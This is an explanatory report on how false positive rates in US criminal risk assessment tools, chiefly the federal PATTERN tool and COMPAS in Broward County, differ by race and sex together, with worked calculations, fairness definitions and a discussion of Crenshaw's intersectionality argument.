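# False positive rates by race and sex together in criminal risk assessment

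## Risk scores, false positives and why race and sex are examined together

A criminal risk assessment tool, or risk tool, is a scoring system that estimates how likely a person is to have a new arrest, return to custody or miss a court date. Courts, prisons and probation offices in the United States use these tools to decide whom to release, how long to hold people and how closely to supervise them. A false positive is a person labelled high risk who then had no recorded reoffending. Several tools produce false positives more often among Black people than among white people. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported such a difference for COMPAS, a commercial tool, and much of the debate since has concerned race alone. But a rate for Black people as a whole is an average over Black men and Black women. The difference between Black and white people may be larger for one sex than for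 the other, or may even be reversed for one sex.

### From a score to a label

Risk tools typically use a few facts about a person, such as age and prior arrests. They leave out race, although criminal history correlates with it. For example, the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, converts age, current charge and criminal history into scores from 1 to 6. DeMichele, Silver and colleagues, in *Testing Predictive Biases at the Intersection of Race-Ethnicity and Sex*, cite a survey in which more than half of pretrial agencies reported using a risk tool.

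Someone has to choose a cut-off, the score at or above which a person is labelled high risk. With a higher cut-off, fewer people who would not reoffend are labelled high risk by mistake, but more people who would reoffend are missed. Choosing the cut-off is therefore partly a judgment about which mistake is worse.

The high-risk label can matter at several points in a criminal case. Before trial, it informs decisions about bail and release. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia let judges use risk tools at sentencing, provided that the sentence stays within the accepted guidelines. *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) gives the example of an offence that deserves five to nine years, for which a high-risk assessment could lead a judge to choose eight. It also reports that Virginia used risk assessment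 at sentencing to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from prison without raising the crime rate. After sentencing, scores inform decisions about parole and early release, and probation officers use them to decide who gets the most intensive supervision and services. At that stage, a high-risk label may help a person get treatment, but it also brings more control, because refusing a service can violate the terms of release.

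### Four measures from one table

Suppose a tool scores 100 people, all of whom are released, and researchers check two years later who has been arrested again. The numbers here are invented.

| | Low-risk label | High-risk label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 40 (true negatives) | 20 (false positives) | 60 |
| New arrest | 10 (false negatives) | 30 (true positives) | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

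The base rate is the share of the group with recorded reoffending, meaning a new arrest, here 40 of 100 people, or 40%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had labelled high risk, 20 of 60, or 33%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had labelled low risk, 10 of 40, or 25%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high risk who had a new arrest, 30 of 50, or 60%.

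The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who were labeled high risk. It is easy to confuse with the share of high-risk labels that turn out wrong. In the table, 20 people were labeled high risk but had no new arrest. They make up 33% of everyone with no new arrest, which is the false positive rate, and 40% of everyone labeled high risk.

The racial gap is one racial group's false positive rate minus that of white people, in percentage points. Chouldechova shows how it can affect penalties under a simple policy that gives everyone rated high-risk the maximum penalty in some range and everyone rated low-risk the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the group's average penalty and that of white people then equals the width of the range multiplied by the gap. If the range is ten months wide and the gap is 30 points, people in the group who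 do not reoffend serve three months more on average than white people who do not reoffend.

All of these measures depend on what the records count as reoffending, which is usually a new arrest. This misclassifies people who commit crimes without being arrested, as well as people whom police arrest without good reason. Skeem and Lowenkamp note that criminal records reflect both who takes part in crime and whom officials choose to arrest and charge, and that researchers disagree about how much each contributes. Racial gaps calculated from arrests are uncertain for the same reason. Researchers also cannot calculate error rates for people who never had the chance to reoffend. DeMichele and colleagues, for instance, left out everyone who stayed in jail for the whole pretrial period.

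### Why different base rates produce different error rates

The four measures are tied together, and Chouldechova gives the equation that ties them. Let p be the base rate in a group of N people. The number who reoffend is pN, and the tool correctly labels a share 1 − FNR of them as high risk, so there are (1 − FNR)pN true positives. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, by the definition of positive predictive value. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

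FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For the table above, this is (40/60) × (40/60) × (75/100), which is 33%, as before.

Suppose a second group of 100 people has a base rate of 20%, with the same positive predictive value of 60% and false negative rate of 25%. Only the first factor changes, from 40/60 to 20/80, and the false positive rate falls from 33% to 12.5%. The tool catches 15 of the 20 people who reoffend. A positive predictive value of 60% then means that it also flags 10 of the 80 people who do not. To equalize the two false positive rates, the tool's designers would have to let the positive predictive value or the false negative rate differ between the groups. The only exception is a tool with no false positives, such as one that predicts perfectly. The middle factor is then zero, and so is the false positive rate in both groups.

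In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, the recidivism rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If positive predictive values and false negative rates were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. She concludes that when recidivism rates differ, error rates must also differ in some way if the high-risk label is equally reliable for both races.

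The equation holds for any group, including Black women or white men. If base rates differ more by race among men than among women, we should expect a larger racial gap in false positive rates among men, even from a tool whose positive predictive value and false negative rate are the same in all four groups. So a difference between the sexes in the size of the racial gap is not by itself evidence that the tool is badly built, though it still shows which people are harmed by the mistakes.

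### Differential prediction

Many psychologists who study testing start by asking whether a score means the same thing for everyone, rather than by looking at false positive rates. A test shows differential prediction when the same score corresponds to different rates of reoffending in different groups. Skeem and Lowenkamp, who also call this predictive bias, regard it as the most important sign that a test is biased. The usual check is to fit one regression line relating scores to reoffending for everyone and see whether any group departs from it systematically. A group is overpredicted if it reoffends less often than a comparison group with the same scores, and underpredicted if it reoffends more often.

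In both of the invented groups above, for example, 60% of people labeled high risk reoffend. Among people labeled low risk, however, 10 of 50 reoffend in the first group (20%) and 5 of 75 in the second (about 7%), so the tool overpredicts reoffending for the second group at that label.

A gap in false positive rates and differential prediction are different problems, and either can occur without the other. A test for differential prediction compares the outcomes of people with the same score. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had labelled high-risk. If 70% of people labelled high-risk and 20% of people labelled low-risk reoffend in each of two groups of 100, there is no differential prediction. But suppose the tool labels 80 people in the first group high-risk. Of these, 24 will not reoffend, out of 40 non-reoffenders in the group, so the false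 positive rate is 60%. If it labels 40 people in the second group high-risk, 12 of that group's 60 non-reoffenders are false positives, a rate of 20%.

Chouldechova found that COMPAS scores corresponded to roughly the same reoffending rates for Black and white defendants, but the error rates differed. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), an analysis of the same tool, reports that men and women have the same error rates despite different base rates, but that a given score corresponds to different reoffending rates for each sex.

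Studies of the federal probation system's Post Conviction Risk Assessment also found different results for race and for sex. Skeem and Lowenkamp examined 34,794 federal offenders and found little evidence that the tool predicts differently for Black and white people. A companion study by Skeem, John Monahan and Lowenkamp, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, found that the tool predicts arrest strongly for both sexes but overestimates women's risk. The direction of the error can also depend on the outcome being predicted. The National Institute of Justice reported that PATTERN, the tool that federal prisons use, overpredicted reoffending for Black men and women relative to white people on some of the general scales and underpredicted it on some of the violent ones.

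Skeem and Lowenkamp argue that group differences in scores may reflect real differences in risk, rooted in unequal circumstances, and so do not show bias in the test. They accept that using such a test may still have unjust consequences. Chouldechova similarly treats fairness as a social and ethical concept that statistics cannot settle. If an audit reports only one of the two quantities, readers cannot infer the other.

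### Crenshaw and the General Motors case

The objection to examining race and sex separately comes from employment law and predates these tools. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, criticised what she called the single-axis framework, in which courts recognised disadvantage by race or by sex but not by the two combined. Her first example was a lawsuit against General Motors.

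The appeals court set out the facts in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970, the company employed one Black woman at its St. Louis plant, as a janitor. Other women worked in the seat and upholstery room, but no Black women did. The company hired 6 Black women for production jobs in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. A recession followed, and in January 1974 the company used a "last hired-first fired" rule to lay off everyone hired after May 24, 1968, including every Black woman in production.

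Five of them sued on behalf of Black women as a class, arguing that the seniority rule prolonged the effects of past discrimination. In May 1976, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled that they could claim "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both." It rejected the sex claim, in part because General Motors had hired women before the Civil Rights Act took effect, though Crenshaw points out that those women were white. The court thought the race claim belonged with another race discrimination suit against the company. When the judge in that suit refused to combine them, the court dismissed the whole action.

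The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit affirmed part of the result and sent part of the case back. It based the affirmance on two new Supreme Court decisions about seniority systems, not on the lower court's reasoning, to which it said it did not "subscribe entirely." The case is therefore better evidence of how one trial court reasoned than of a settled rule of law.

Crenshaw argued that the trial court had tested for sex discrimination by looking at white women and would have tested for race discrimination by looking at Black men, so Black women were protected only as far as their experience matched one or the other. Black women, she wrote, may experience discrimination much as white women do, much as Black men do, in both ways at once, or in a form specific to Black women.

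Another of her cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, shows a practical difficulty. The court would not let the plaintiff, a Black woman, represent all women or use the overall statistics on sex. She had to rely on figures for Black women alone, and the court narrowed those to women it considered qualified, which left too few to prove anything. Anyone who divides data by both race and sex faces this problem, because each division leaves fewer people from whom to estimate a rate.

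A single-attribute audit, which compares groups by race alone or by sex alone, is the statistical counterpart of the trial court's approach. An intersectional audit compares groups that combine two or more attributes, such as Black women. DeMichele and colleagues cite Crenshaw as their reason for comparing intersectional groups, and say that earlier tests of pretrial tools examined race or sex only separately. Some philosophers doubt that this captures what she meant. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that equal rates across subgroups reveal little about racism and sexism as structures of power, which are the real subject of intersectional thought. Kong also argues that an auditor must either keep splitting groups into smaller ones or stop at an arbitrary point. These are reasonable objections to calling a tool fair because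 its rates match, but much weaker objections to calculating the rates, which can at least reveal a disparity that a coarser comparison hides.

### How a tool can pass both single checks

The following example adapts one from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Their imaginary classifier selects every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. It therefore selects half of each race and half of each sex. A milder version, with 100 people in each group and no new arrests among any of them, looks like this:

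| People with no new arrest | Number | High-risk label | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Black women | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| White men | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| White women | 100 | 40 | 40% |

An auditor who compares the races finds 50 false positives among 200 Black people and 50 among 200 white people, a rate of 25% for each. Men and women also each have a rate of 25%. But the rate is 30 points higher for Black men than for white men, and 30 points lower for Black women than for white women. These gaps cancel when men and women are counted together, so the pooled racial gap is zero. Under the ten-month penalty range described earlier, Black men would serve three months more on average than white men, and Black women three months less than white women.

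Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts, and stress that it can happen by accident. In an earlier version of her paper, Chouldechova (2016) had already warned that equal error rates overall do not guarantee equal rates within finer groups. Her example was people with similar criminal records, but the same arithmetic applies to groups defined by race and sex together. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes later experiments in which common methods for making classifiers fair often passed checks on one attribute at a time but left substantial disparities between combined groups.

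Exact cancellation requires an unusually balanced population, however, and most people in the criminal justice system are men. If the four rates in the table stay the same but there are 400 men and 100 women of each race, the false positive rate is 170 of 500, or 34%, for Black people and 80 of 500, or 16%, for white people. A check on race now shows an 18-point gap, which understates the gap among men and has the wrong sign for women. The check on sex still shows 25% for both men and women.

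Pooling men and women can also create a racial gap that exists in neither sex. Suppose a tool has a false positive rate of 40% for men and 10% for women, regardless of race. If men make up 80% of the Black people with no new arrest and 60% of the white people with no new arrest, the pooled rates are 34% for Black people and 28% for white people, a gap of 6 points.

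## PATTERN in US federal prisons: a large racial gap among men and a small one among women

The Federal Bureau of Prisons assesses risk with PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. The government publishes the tool's error counts by race within each sex. Among people who did not reoffend, the latest published data show that 41% of Black men and 19% of white men had a high-risk label on the main scale, compared with 13% of Black women and 11% of white women.

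### What PATTERN decides

The *First Step Act of 2018* required the US Justice Department to build a system that rates every federal prisoner as minimum, low, medium or high risk of reoffending. The rating affects how soon a person can leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in approved programmes. Those at minimum or low risk earn 5 more days if their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments. The credits count towards early supervised release or an earlier move to a halfway house or home confinement. People serving sentences for any of a long list of offences cannot earn them.

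A second consequence is that people at medium or high risk must petition the warden before the Bureau will apply their credits. This is reported in *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The audit also found that the Bureau does not tie credits to attendance. Eligible people earn them by staying in "earning status", which mostly means completing certain self-assessments and not declining recommended programmes.

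Over 360 days, a person earns 180 days of credit at the higher rate and 120 at the lower one. A false positive can therefore mean 60 fewer days of credit a year, as well as the need to petition. These consequences start at the medium level, so the Bureau divides the four levels into two groups between low and medium. From here on, "high-risk" means medium or high.

PATTERN consists of four instruments, two for men and two for women. For each sex, one predicts general reoffending and the other predicts arrest for a violent act. General reoffending means any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years, excluding traffic offences other than drink-driving. According to GAO, men and women have separate scales because their risk factors differ, and the Bureau says separate models predict more accurately. Using sex in a score has led to legal disputes over another tool, COMPAS.

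Each instrument adds up points. On the men's general scale, being under 26 adds 35 points and being over 60 adds none. Criminal history can add as many as 40, while finishing programmes or having a high school diploma subtracts points. The cut-off on the general scales is 40 points for men and 39 for women, and on the violent scales it is 25 for men and 12 for women. A 35-year-old man with a middling criminal record (seven to nine points under the federal sentencing guidelines) gets 45 points from his age and record alone, which is above the general cut-off.

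The extra credits require a lower-risk label on both the general and the violent instrument. The two instruments agree on whether a person is lower-risk for 88.5% of men and 86.9% of women.

### What the First Step Act requires on race

The Act requires the Attorney General to review the tool every year and publish the results. Each review must compare reoffending rates "among similarly classified prisoners" and identify any "unwarranted disparities", including those between demographic groups. The Attorney General must then update the tool to reduce these disparities "to the greatest extent possible". In its reviews, the Justice Department treats this as a mandate for racial and ethnic neutrality.

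"Similarly classified" prisoners are those with the same risk level, so Congress was asking whether each risk level corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in every group. This concerns predictive value and differential prediction rather than false positive rates. The Act does not define "unwarranted" or specify whether reviewers should combine race with sex. The reviews compare Black men with white men, and Black women with white women, because PATTERN has separate instruments for men and women.

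### The August 2024 review

The latest figures come from the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), which the Institute commissioned from two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque. The review covers 35,136 men and 5,157 women who left federal prison between October 1, 2018 and September 30, 2019. It excludes people whom another jurisdiction was waiting to take into custody, people known to have died within three years, and 2,424 people whose first prison assessment used an older form.

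PATTERN came into use in January 2020, so nobody in this group had a score at the time. The consultants calculated one for each person from prison records, as of the last assessment before release, and counted new arrests and returns to custody for three years. The labels cannot have affected how long these people stayed in prison or how officials treated them afterwards, which makes the error rates easier to interpret. But only 57% of the men and 88% of the women were eligible for the extra credits, so the error rates include many people who could not have earned those credits whatever their label.

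In January 2026, GAO still described the August 2024 review of PATTERN as the most recent, although the Act calls for one every year. The list in the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* ends with that review and a September 2024 report on a companion tool that assesses prisoners' needs. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) tested PATTERN outside the official series, in a journal article titled *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*. The Bureau still uses PATTERN under its policy *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives*, dated May 7, 2026.

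### The gap among men and the gap among women

The review rounds error rates to whole percentages and gives the underlying counts in an appendix. The gaps, intervals and splits in the rest of this section were calculated for this report from those counts, except those credited to the Institute. The counts for Black and white people on the general scales are as follows.

| | Did not reoffend | Of these, labelled high risk | False positive rate | Base rate |
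|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 7,373 | 2,994 | 40.6% | 50.0% |
| White men | 6,175 | 1,172 | 19.0% | 43.2% |
| Black women | 908 | 119 | 13.1% | 26.6% |
| White women | 1,389 | 155 | 11.2% | 34.2% |

Among men and women together, 3,113 of the 8,281 Black people who did not reoffend had a high-risk label (37.6%), compared with 1,327 of the 7,564 white people who did not reoffend (17.5%). The gap is 20.0 percentage points overall, 21.6 among men and 1.9 among women.

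Chance does not account for the contrast. The 95% interval for the racial gap is about 20 to 23 points among men and about -1 to 5 points among women, so the data are compatible with either no gap or a modest one among women. The difference between the two gaps is 19.7 points, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 23. These intervals treat the people released in 2019 as a sample from a longer run of similar releases. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) shows much the same pattern for people released in fiscal 2018, with false positive rates of 39% for Black men, 19% for white men, and 11% for both Black and white women.

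If everyone in the table could earn credits and kept the same label throughout, Black men who did not reoffend would lose on average 13 more days of credit a year than white men who did not reoffend (21.6% of 60 days). Among women, the difference would be about one day. In practice, credits also depend on the violent scale, and the review does not give error rates by race for the two labels combined.

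### Splitting the pooled gap

When men and women are pooled, a racial gap in false positive rates can arise in two ways. Black and white people of the same sex may have different rates, or one racial group may include a larger share of men, who have higher rates than women. Men make up 89.0% of the Black people who did not reoffend and 81.6% of the white people who did not.

To separate the two, suppose the white group had the same mix of men and women as the Black group, while white men and white women kept their own rates. The overall white rate would then be 89.0% of 19.0 plus 11.0% of 11.2, which is 18.1%. The actual white rate is 17.5%, so the different mix of men and women accounts for 0.6 points of the pooled gap. The remaining 19.5 points, from 18.1% to 37.6%, come from differences between Black and white people of the same sex. (The parts add to 20.0 before rounding.)

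The split depends somewhat on which group's mix of men and women is used. If the Black group is given the white group's mix instead, 18.0 points of the gap come from differences within each sex and 2.0 from the mix. Either way, hardly any of PATTERN's pooled gap comes from counting men and women together.

The pooled gap of 19.5 points is close to the gap among men but ten times the gap among women. Men contribute 19.3 of those points and women 0.2, because women are only 11% of the Black people who did not reoffend. Even a 20-point gap among women, in either direction, would have moved the pooled gap by only about two points.

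With men and women pooled, the false positive rate on the general scales is 3.1 points higher for Hispanic people than for white people. The rate is 4.5 points higher for Hispanic men than for white men, but 2.2 points lower for Hispanic women than for white women. The interval for the difference among women runs from about -5 points to just above zero, so the reversal is likely but not certain.

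### Do base rates explain it?

Chouldechova's identity suggests that base rates could explain the pattern, because a higher base rate raises the false positive rate when predictive value and the false negative rate stay the same. Black men reoffended more often than white men (50.0% against 43.2%), but Black women reoffended less often than white women (26.6% against 34.2%).

The counts make it possible to see how far this goes. For white men the positive predictive value is 71.6% and the false negative rate is 37.0%. With those two values and the base rate of Black men, the identity gives

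(50.0/50.0) × (28.4/71.6) × (63.0/100) = 25%

The actual false positive rate for Black men is 41%. Their higher base rate alone would raise the rate from 19% to 25%, which accounts for 6 of the 21.6 points. The same calculation for Black women, using white women's predictive value of 62.7% and false negative rate of 64.0%, gives about 8%. Base rates alone would therefore give Black women a lower false positive rate than white women, but their actual rate was slightly higher, at 13% compared with 11%.

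Because the identity is a product, the ratio of two false positive rates splits exactly into three factors:

| Black people relative to white people of the same sex | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p) | 1.32 | 0.70 |
| Wrong high-risk labels per correct one, (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| Share of reoffenders labelled high risk, 1 − FNR | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| False positive rate (product, before rounding) | 2.14 | 1.17 |

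The second and third rows are similar for men and women. In both sexes, high-risk labels are less reliable for Black people than for white people, and the tool flags a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. The first row differs by sex. Black women reoffend at a lower rate than white women, which offsets most of the effect of the other two factors. Black men reoffend at a higher rate than white men, which adds to that effect. The small gap among women is therefore weak evidence that the tool works equally well for Black and white women.

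Predictive value and the false negative rate depend on the people being scored as well as on the tool, but this exercise treats them as properties of the tool alone. If more people in one group have high scores, the tool will flag a larger share of that group's reoffenders. The group's false negative rate will then be lower, even if a given score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in every group. The 16 points that base rates leave unexplained among men therefore don't measure bias. The base rates are also uncertain because they come from arrests and returns to custody, which may reflect differences in policing.

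### The objection that such gaps reflect the populations

The review discusses the predictive values in its error table but not the false positive rates. A possible reason appears in a footnote, which quotes a 2021 chapter by Goel, Shroff, Skeem and Slobogin. They argue that such gaps are often better evidence of differences between the groups than of bias in the tool.

Even a tool with no differential prediction can have a higher false positive rate in a group with more people above the cut-off. On this view, an auditor should blame the tool only if people from different groups with the same score reoffend at different rates.

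The National Institute of Justice ran that test with regressions of reoffending on score and race, separately for each instrument. On the general scales, Black men were on average 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, and Black women were 7.9 points less likely than white women. These gaps had grown from 5.0 and 6.9 points the year before. Hispanic men and women were each more than 4 points less likely to reoffend than their white counterparts. The tool therefore overpredicted for all these groups, which the Institute calls its leading concern about PATTERN. It notes that changes in arrest rates over time may have influenced the results, but overprediction for Black women already existed in the data used to build the tool.

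The raw figures show the same pattern. At medium risk, 55% of Black men and 63% of white men reoffended, as did 46% of Black women and 59% of white women. At each of the four risk levels, Black people reoffended less often than white people of the same sex.

So the objection does not clear PATTERN, but it may still account for much of the gap among men. If Black men had kept their actual risk levels but reoffended at each level as often as white men did, their false positive rate would have been 36.8%. By this estimate, about 18 of the 21.6 percentage points arise because a larger share of Black men are rated medium or high risk, and about 4 because the levels overstate their risk relative to white men. The same calculation for Black women gives a rate of 11.5%, barely above the 11.2% for white women, so nearly all of the small gap among women comes from overprediction.

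Population differences explain either 6 or 18 points of the gap among men, depending on what one holds fixed. The second figure is the better test of the objection, because it keeps the meaning of each risk level constant and lets the false negative rate vary. It also takes the risk levels as given, and those depend on what the tool counts. Having seven or more criminal history points adds at least 24 points to the score, and 59% of Black men and 39% of white men had that many, compared with 22% of Black women and 25% of white women. Average scores follow the same pattern, at 42.8 for Black men and 29.8 for white men, but 20.5 for Black women and 20.3 for white women.

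These data cannot show whether the difference in men's records reflects conduct or enforcement. The National Institute of Justice writes that it is often difficult or impossible to tell whether a group difference is genuine or the product of systemic bias. Whatever the source of the gap, 41% of Black men who stayed out of trouble after release would have had a label that slows their earning of credits.

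The racial gap in false positive rates is mainly among men, but overprediction is as much a problem among women as among men, and slightly more of one by the review's estimates.

### Differences and ratios on the violent scales

On the general scales, the racial gap is larger among men, both in percentage points and as a ratio. On the violent scales, the gap in percentage points is about five times as large among men, but the ratio is slightly larger among women. Among people with no violent arrest, 47.5% of Black men and 28.9% of white men had a high-risk label, a gap of 18.6 points and a ratio of 1.64. The rates were 8.5% for Black women and 5.0% for white women, a gap of 3.5 points and a ratio of 1.70.

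The ratio for women is imprecise because it rests on 98 Black women and 101 white women with false positives. The ratio for men falls well within its 95% interval, which runs from about 1.3 to 2.2. The review also marks the results for white women on this scale as less certain, because only 12 white women with a high-risk label went on to have a violent arrest. The relative gap may be comparable for women and men, but the data do not establish that it is larger among women.

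A difference in percentage points shows how many more people are mislabeled in one group than in another. Among men with no violent arrest, the tool labeled 186 more of every 1,000 Black men high-risk than of every 1,000 white men. Among women, the difference was 35 per 1,000. A ratio compares individuals' chances of being mislabeled, and it can reveal a disparity that looks trivial in points because the tool flags few people in either group. But a ratio changes if one counts correct labels instead of mistakes. Black men with no violent arrest were 0.74 times as likely as white men to have a correct low-risk label, and Black women were 0.96 times as likely as white women. By that ratio, the disparity is again larger among men. The difference in points is the same size either way, which is a good reason to report it first and give the ratio beside it.

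The violent scales also show that a group can have a higher false positive rate even when the tool underpredicts for it. With scores held constant, Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men to have a violent arrest, and Black women 1.6 points more likely than white women, so the tool underpredicted for Black people. Yet the false positive gap among men is nearly as large as on the general scale. Base rates differ much more on the violent scale, at 24.8% for Black men and 13.0% for white men. If Black men had white men's predictive value and false negative rate, the identity would give them a false positive rate of 64%, compared with the actual 47%. An auditor who treated any departure from the identity's figure as bias would conclude that the violent scale favours Black men.

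### Native American men

The highest false positive rate in the review belongs to neither Black nor white people. The National Institute of Justice gives these rates for all five groups, in per cent:

| | General, men | General, women | Violent, men | Violent, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19 | 11 | 29 | 5 |
| Black | 41 | 13 | 47 | 9 |
| Hispanic | 23 | 9 | 32 | 5 |
| Native American | 41 | 11 | 67 | 20 |
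| Asian | 12 | 1 | 20 | 5 |

Of 1,030 Native American men with no violent arrest, 691 had a high-risk label on the violent scale. The base rate for Native American men, 27.5%, was only slightly higher than for Black men, so base rates do not explain why their false positive rate was 20 points higher. Their records explain more of the gap. Nearly 70% were serving a sentence for a violent offence, compared with 43% of Black men and 28% of white men. In the previous ten years, 43% had a serious violent act on record, compared with 17% of Black men and 11% of white men. Together, these two factors add 19 to 21 points to a man's score, on a scale where the cut-off is 25.

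The regression found no statistically significant differential prediction for Native American men on this scale, even though two-thirds of those with no violent arrest had a high-risk label. A reviewer who looked only at the regression would miss this. On the general scale, Native American men have the same 41% false positive rate as Black men, but the tool underpredicts their reoffending by 12.5 points rather than overpredicting it. The figures for women are much less reliable because the cohort included only 248 Native American women and 96 Asian women.

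### Moving the cut-offs and changing the outcome

In April 2022 the Attorney General raised PATTERN's cut-off between low and medium risk on both general scales. According to the National Institute of Justice, the aims were to let more people earn the extra credits, reduce racial disparities and keep protecting public safety. Disparities in who qualified narrowed for every group on both scales, except that the ratio between white and Hispanic women stayed the same. The 41% and 19% for men reflect the higher cut-offs.

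Moving the cut-off does not correct overprediction, because the scores keep the same meaning, but it does change the false positive rates. If only the top level, 55 points and above, counted as high risk, the false positive rate would fall to 14.7% for Black men and 6.5% for white men. The gap would shrink from 21.6 points to 8.2, but the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate would rise from 2.14 to 2.26. The share of reoffenders not labelled high risk would also rise, from 23% to 55% among Black men and from 37% to 65% among white men.

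A more fundamental proposal is to have PATTERN predict new convictions instead of new arrests. Outside experts and advocates urged the department to consider this in 2022, and in September 2023 the Bureau announced a partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, to build the necessary data. If police arrest some groups more readily on weak evidence, predicting convictions would remove part of that distortion. The National Institute of Justice thinks the change might reduce some of the differential prediction. But convictions have their own biases, since they depend on prosecutors and on who can afford to fight a charge.

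The change might also make the false positive gap look worse at first. People who were arrested but not convicted would count as not having reoffended, and the current tool has labelled most arrested men high risk. If, for illustration, 1,000 of the 7,377 Black men who reoffended had no conviction or return to custody, and the tool had flagged them at the same rate as the rest, the false positive rate for Black men would rise from 41% to 45%. The rate for white men would rise too, by an amount that depends on how many of those arrested had no conviction or return to custody. Only a tool rebuilt to predict convictions could be expected to do better, and in January 2026 GAO reported that it was still too soon to tell whether researchers could collect and use the data.

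## COMPAS in Broward County: race, sex and the two combined

PATTERN scores men and women on separate instruments, but Broward County, Florida, scored everyone on the same version of COMPAS. In the county's data, false positives were about twice as common among Black defendants as among white defendants, and equally common among men and women. Yet women labeled high-risk were less likely to reoffend than men with the same label. Counts by race and sex together have been published for the tool's violent scale, where the gap between Black and white defendants' false positive rates was 17 percentage points among men and 10 among women.

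### ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's reply

COMPAS, a tool from Equivant (formerly Northpointe), uses answers to a long questionnaire and official records to produce scores from 1 to 10 for general reoffending, violent reoffending and missing court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

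*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how ProPublica tested the tool. The journalists obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people, kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The journalists defined reoffending as a new offence that led to a jail booking within two years, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missing court. They set the cut-off at 5 because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. From here on, "high-risk" means a score of 5 or more.

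The journalists' main comparison covers 7,214 people. Among those with no recorded reoffending, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (44.8%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%) had a high-risk label, a gap of 21 points. Among those who did reoffend, the tool had labelled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low-risk. When the journalists raised the cut-off to 8, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap roughly halved to 11 points, but the Black defendants' rate went from about twice the white defendants' rate to about three times.

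Northpointe replied that the journalists had chosen the wrong measure. In its view, a fair tool's high-risk label is equally reliable for each race, and by that standard COMPAS did not disfavour Black defendants. Of those labelled high-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) later concluded, with 90% confidence, that this predictive value was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants.

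Both sets of figures are correct. Chouldechova showed that error rates and predictive value cannot all be equal across races when base rates differ. The two sides disagreed about which measure should count, and neither side's figures separated Black women from Black men.

### An error in the data

Northpointe's reply relied on ProPublica's data, which contained a mistake that neither side noticed. The criminal records ran to the end of March 2016, so only people scored by April 1, 2014 could be followed for two years. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that, among people scored after that date, ProPublica had kept the 998 who reoffended but dropped those who did not. Removing those 998 people lowers the overall base rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%.

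| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

Removing the 998 people doesn't change the false positive rates, because all of them reoffended and the rate is calculated only from people who did not. The overall false negative rate barely changes, from 37.4% to 37.3%, because they had high-risk labels about as often as the other reoffenders (62% against 63%).

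ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, and so does the direction of Northpointe's, since the predictive value is still higher for Black defendants. But the high-risk label is less reliable than either side believed. About half of the people labeled high-risk did not reoffend within two years. Researchers who divide these data by race and sex together can safely use the false positive rates, but the base rates and predictive values are too high without the correction. Barenstein notes that ProPublica's file for violent reoffending has the same fault.

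### Men and women with the same label

ProPublica also briefly compared men with women. Larson and colleagues estimate that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, and warn that officials reading the score may overlook this difference. *Algorithmic Fairness* repeats the comparison with simple counts and a cut-off of 5, and finds that 303 of 591 high-risk women (51.3%) and 1,732 of 2,726 high-risk men (63.5%) reoffended. Women received scores one to two points higher than men with the same actual risk.

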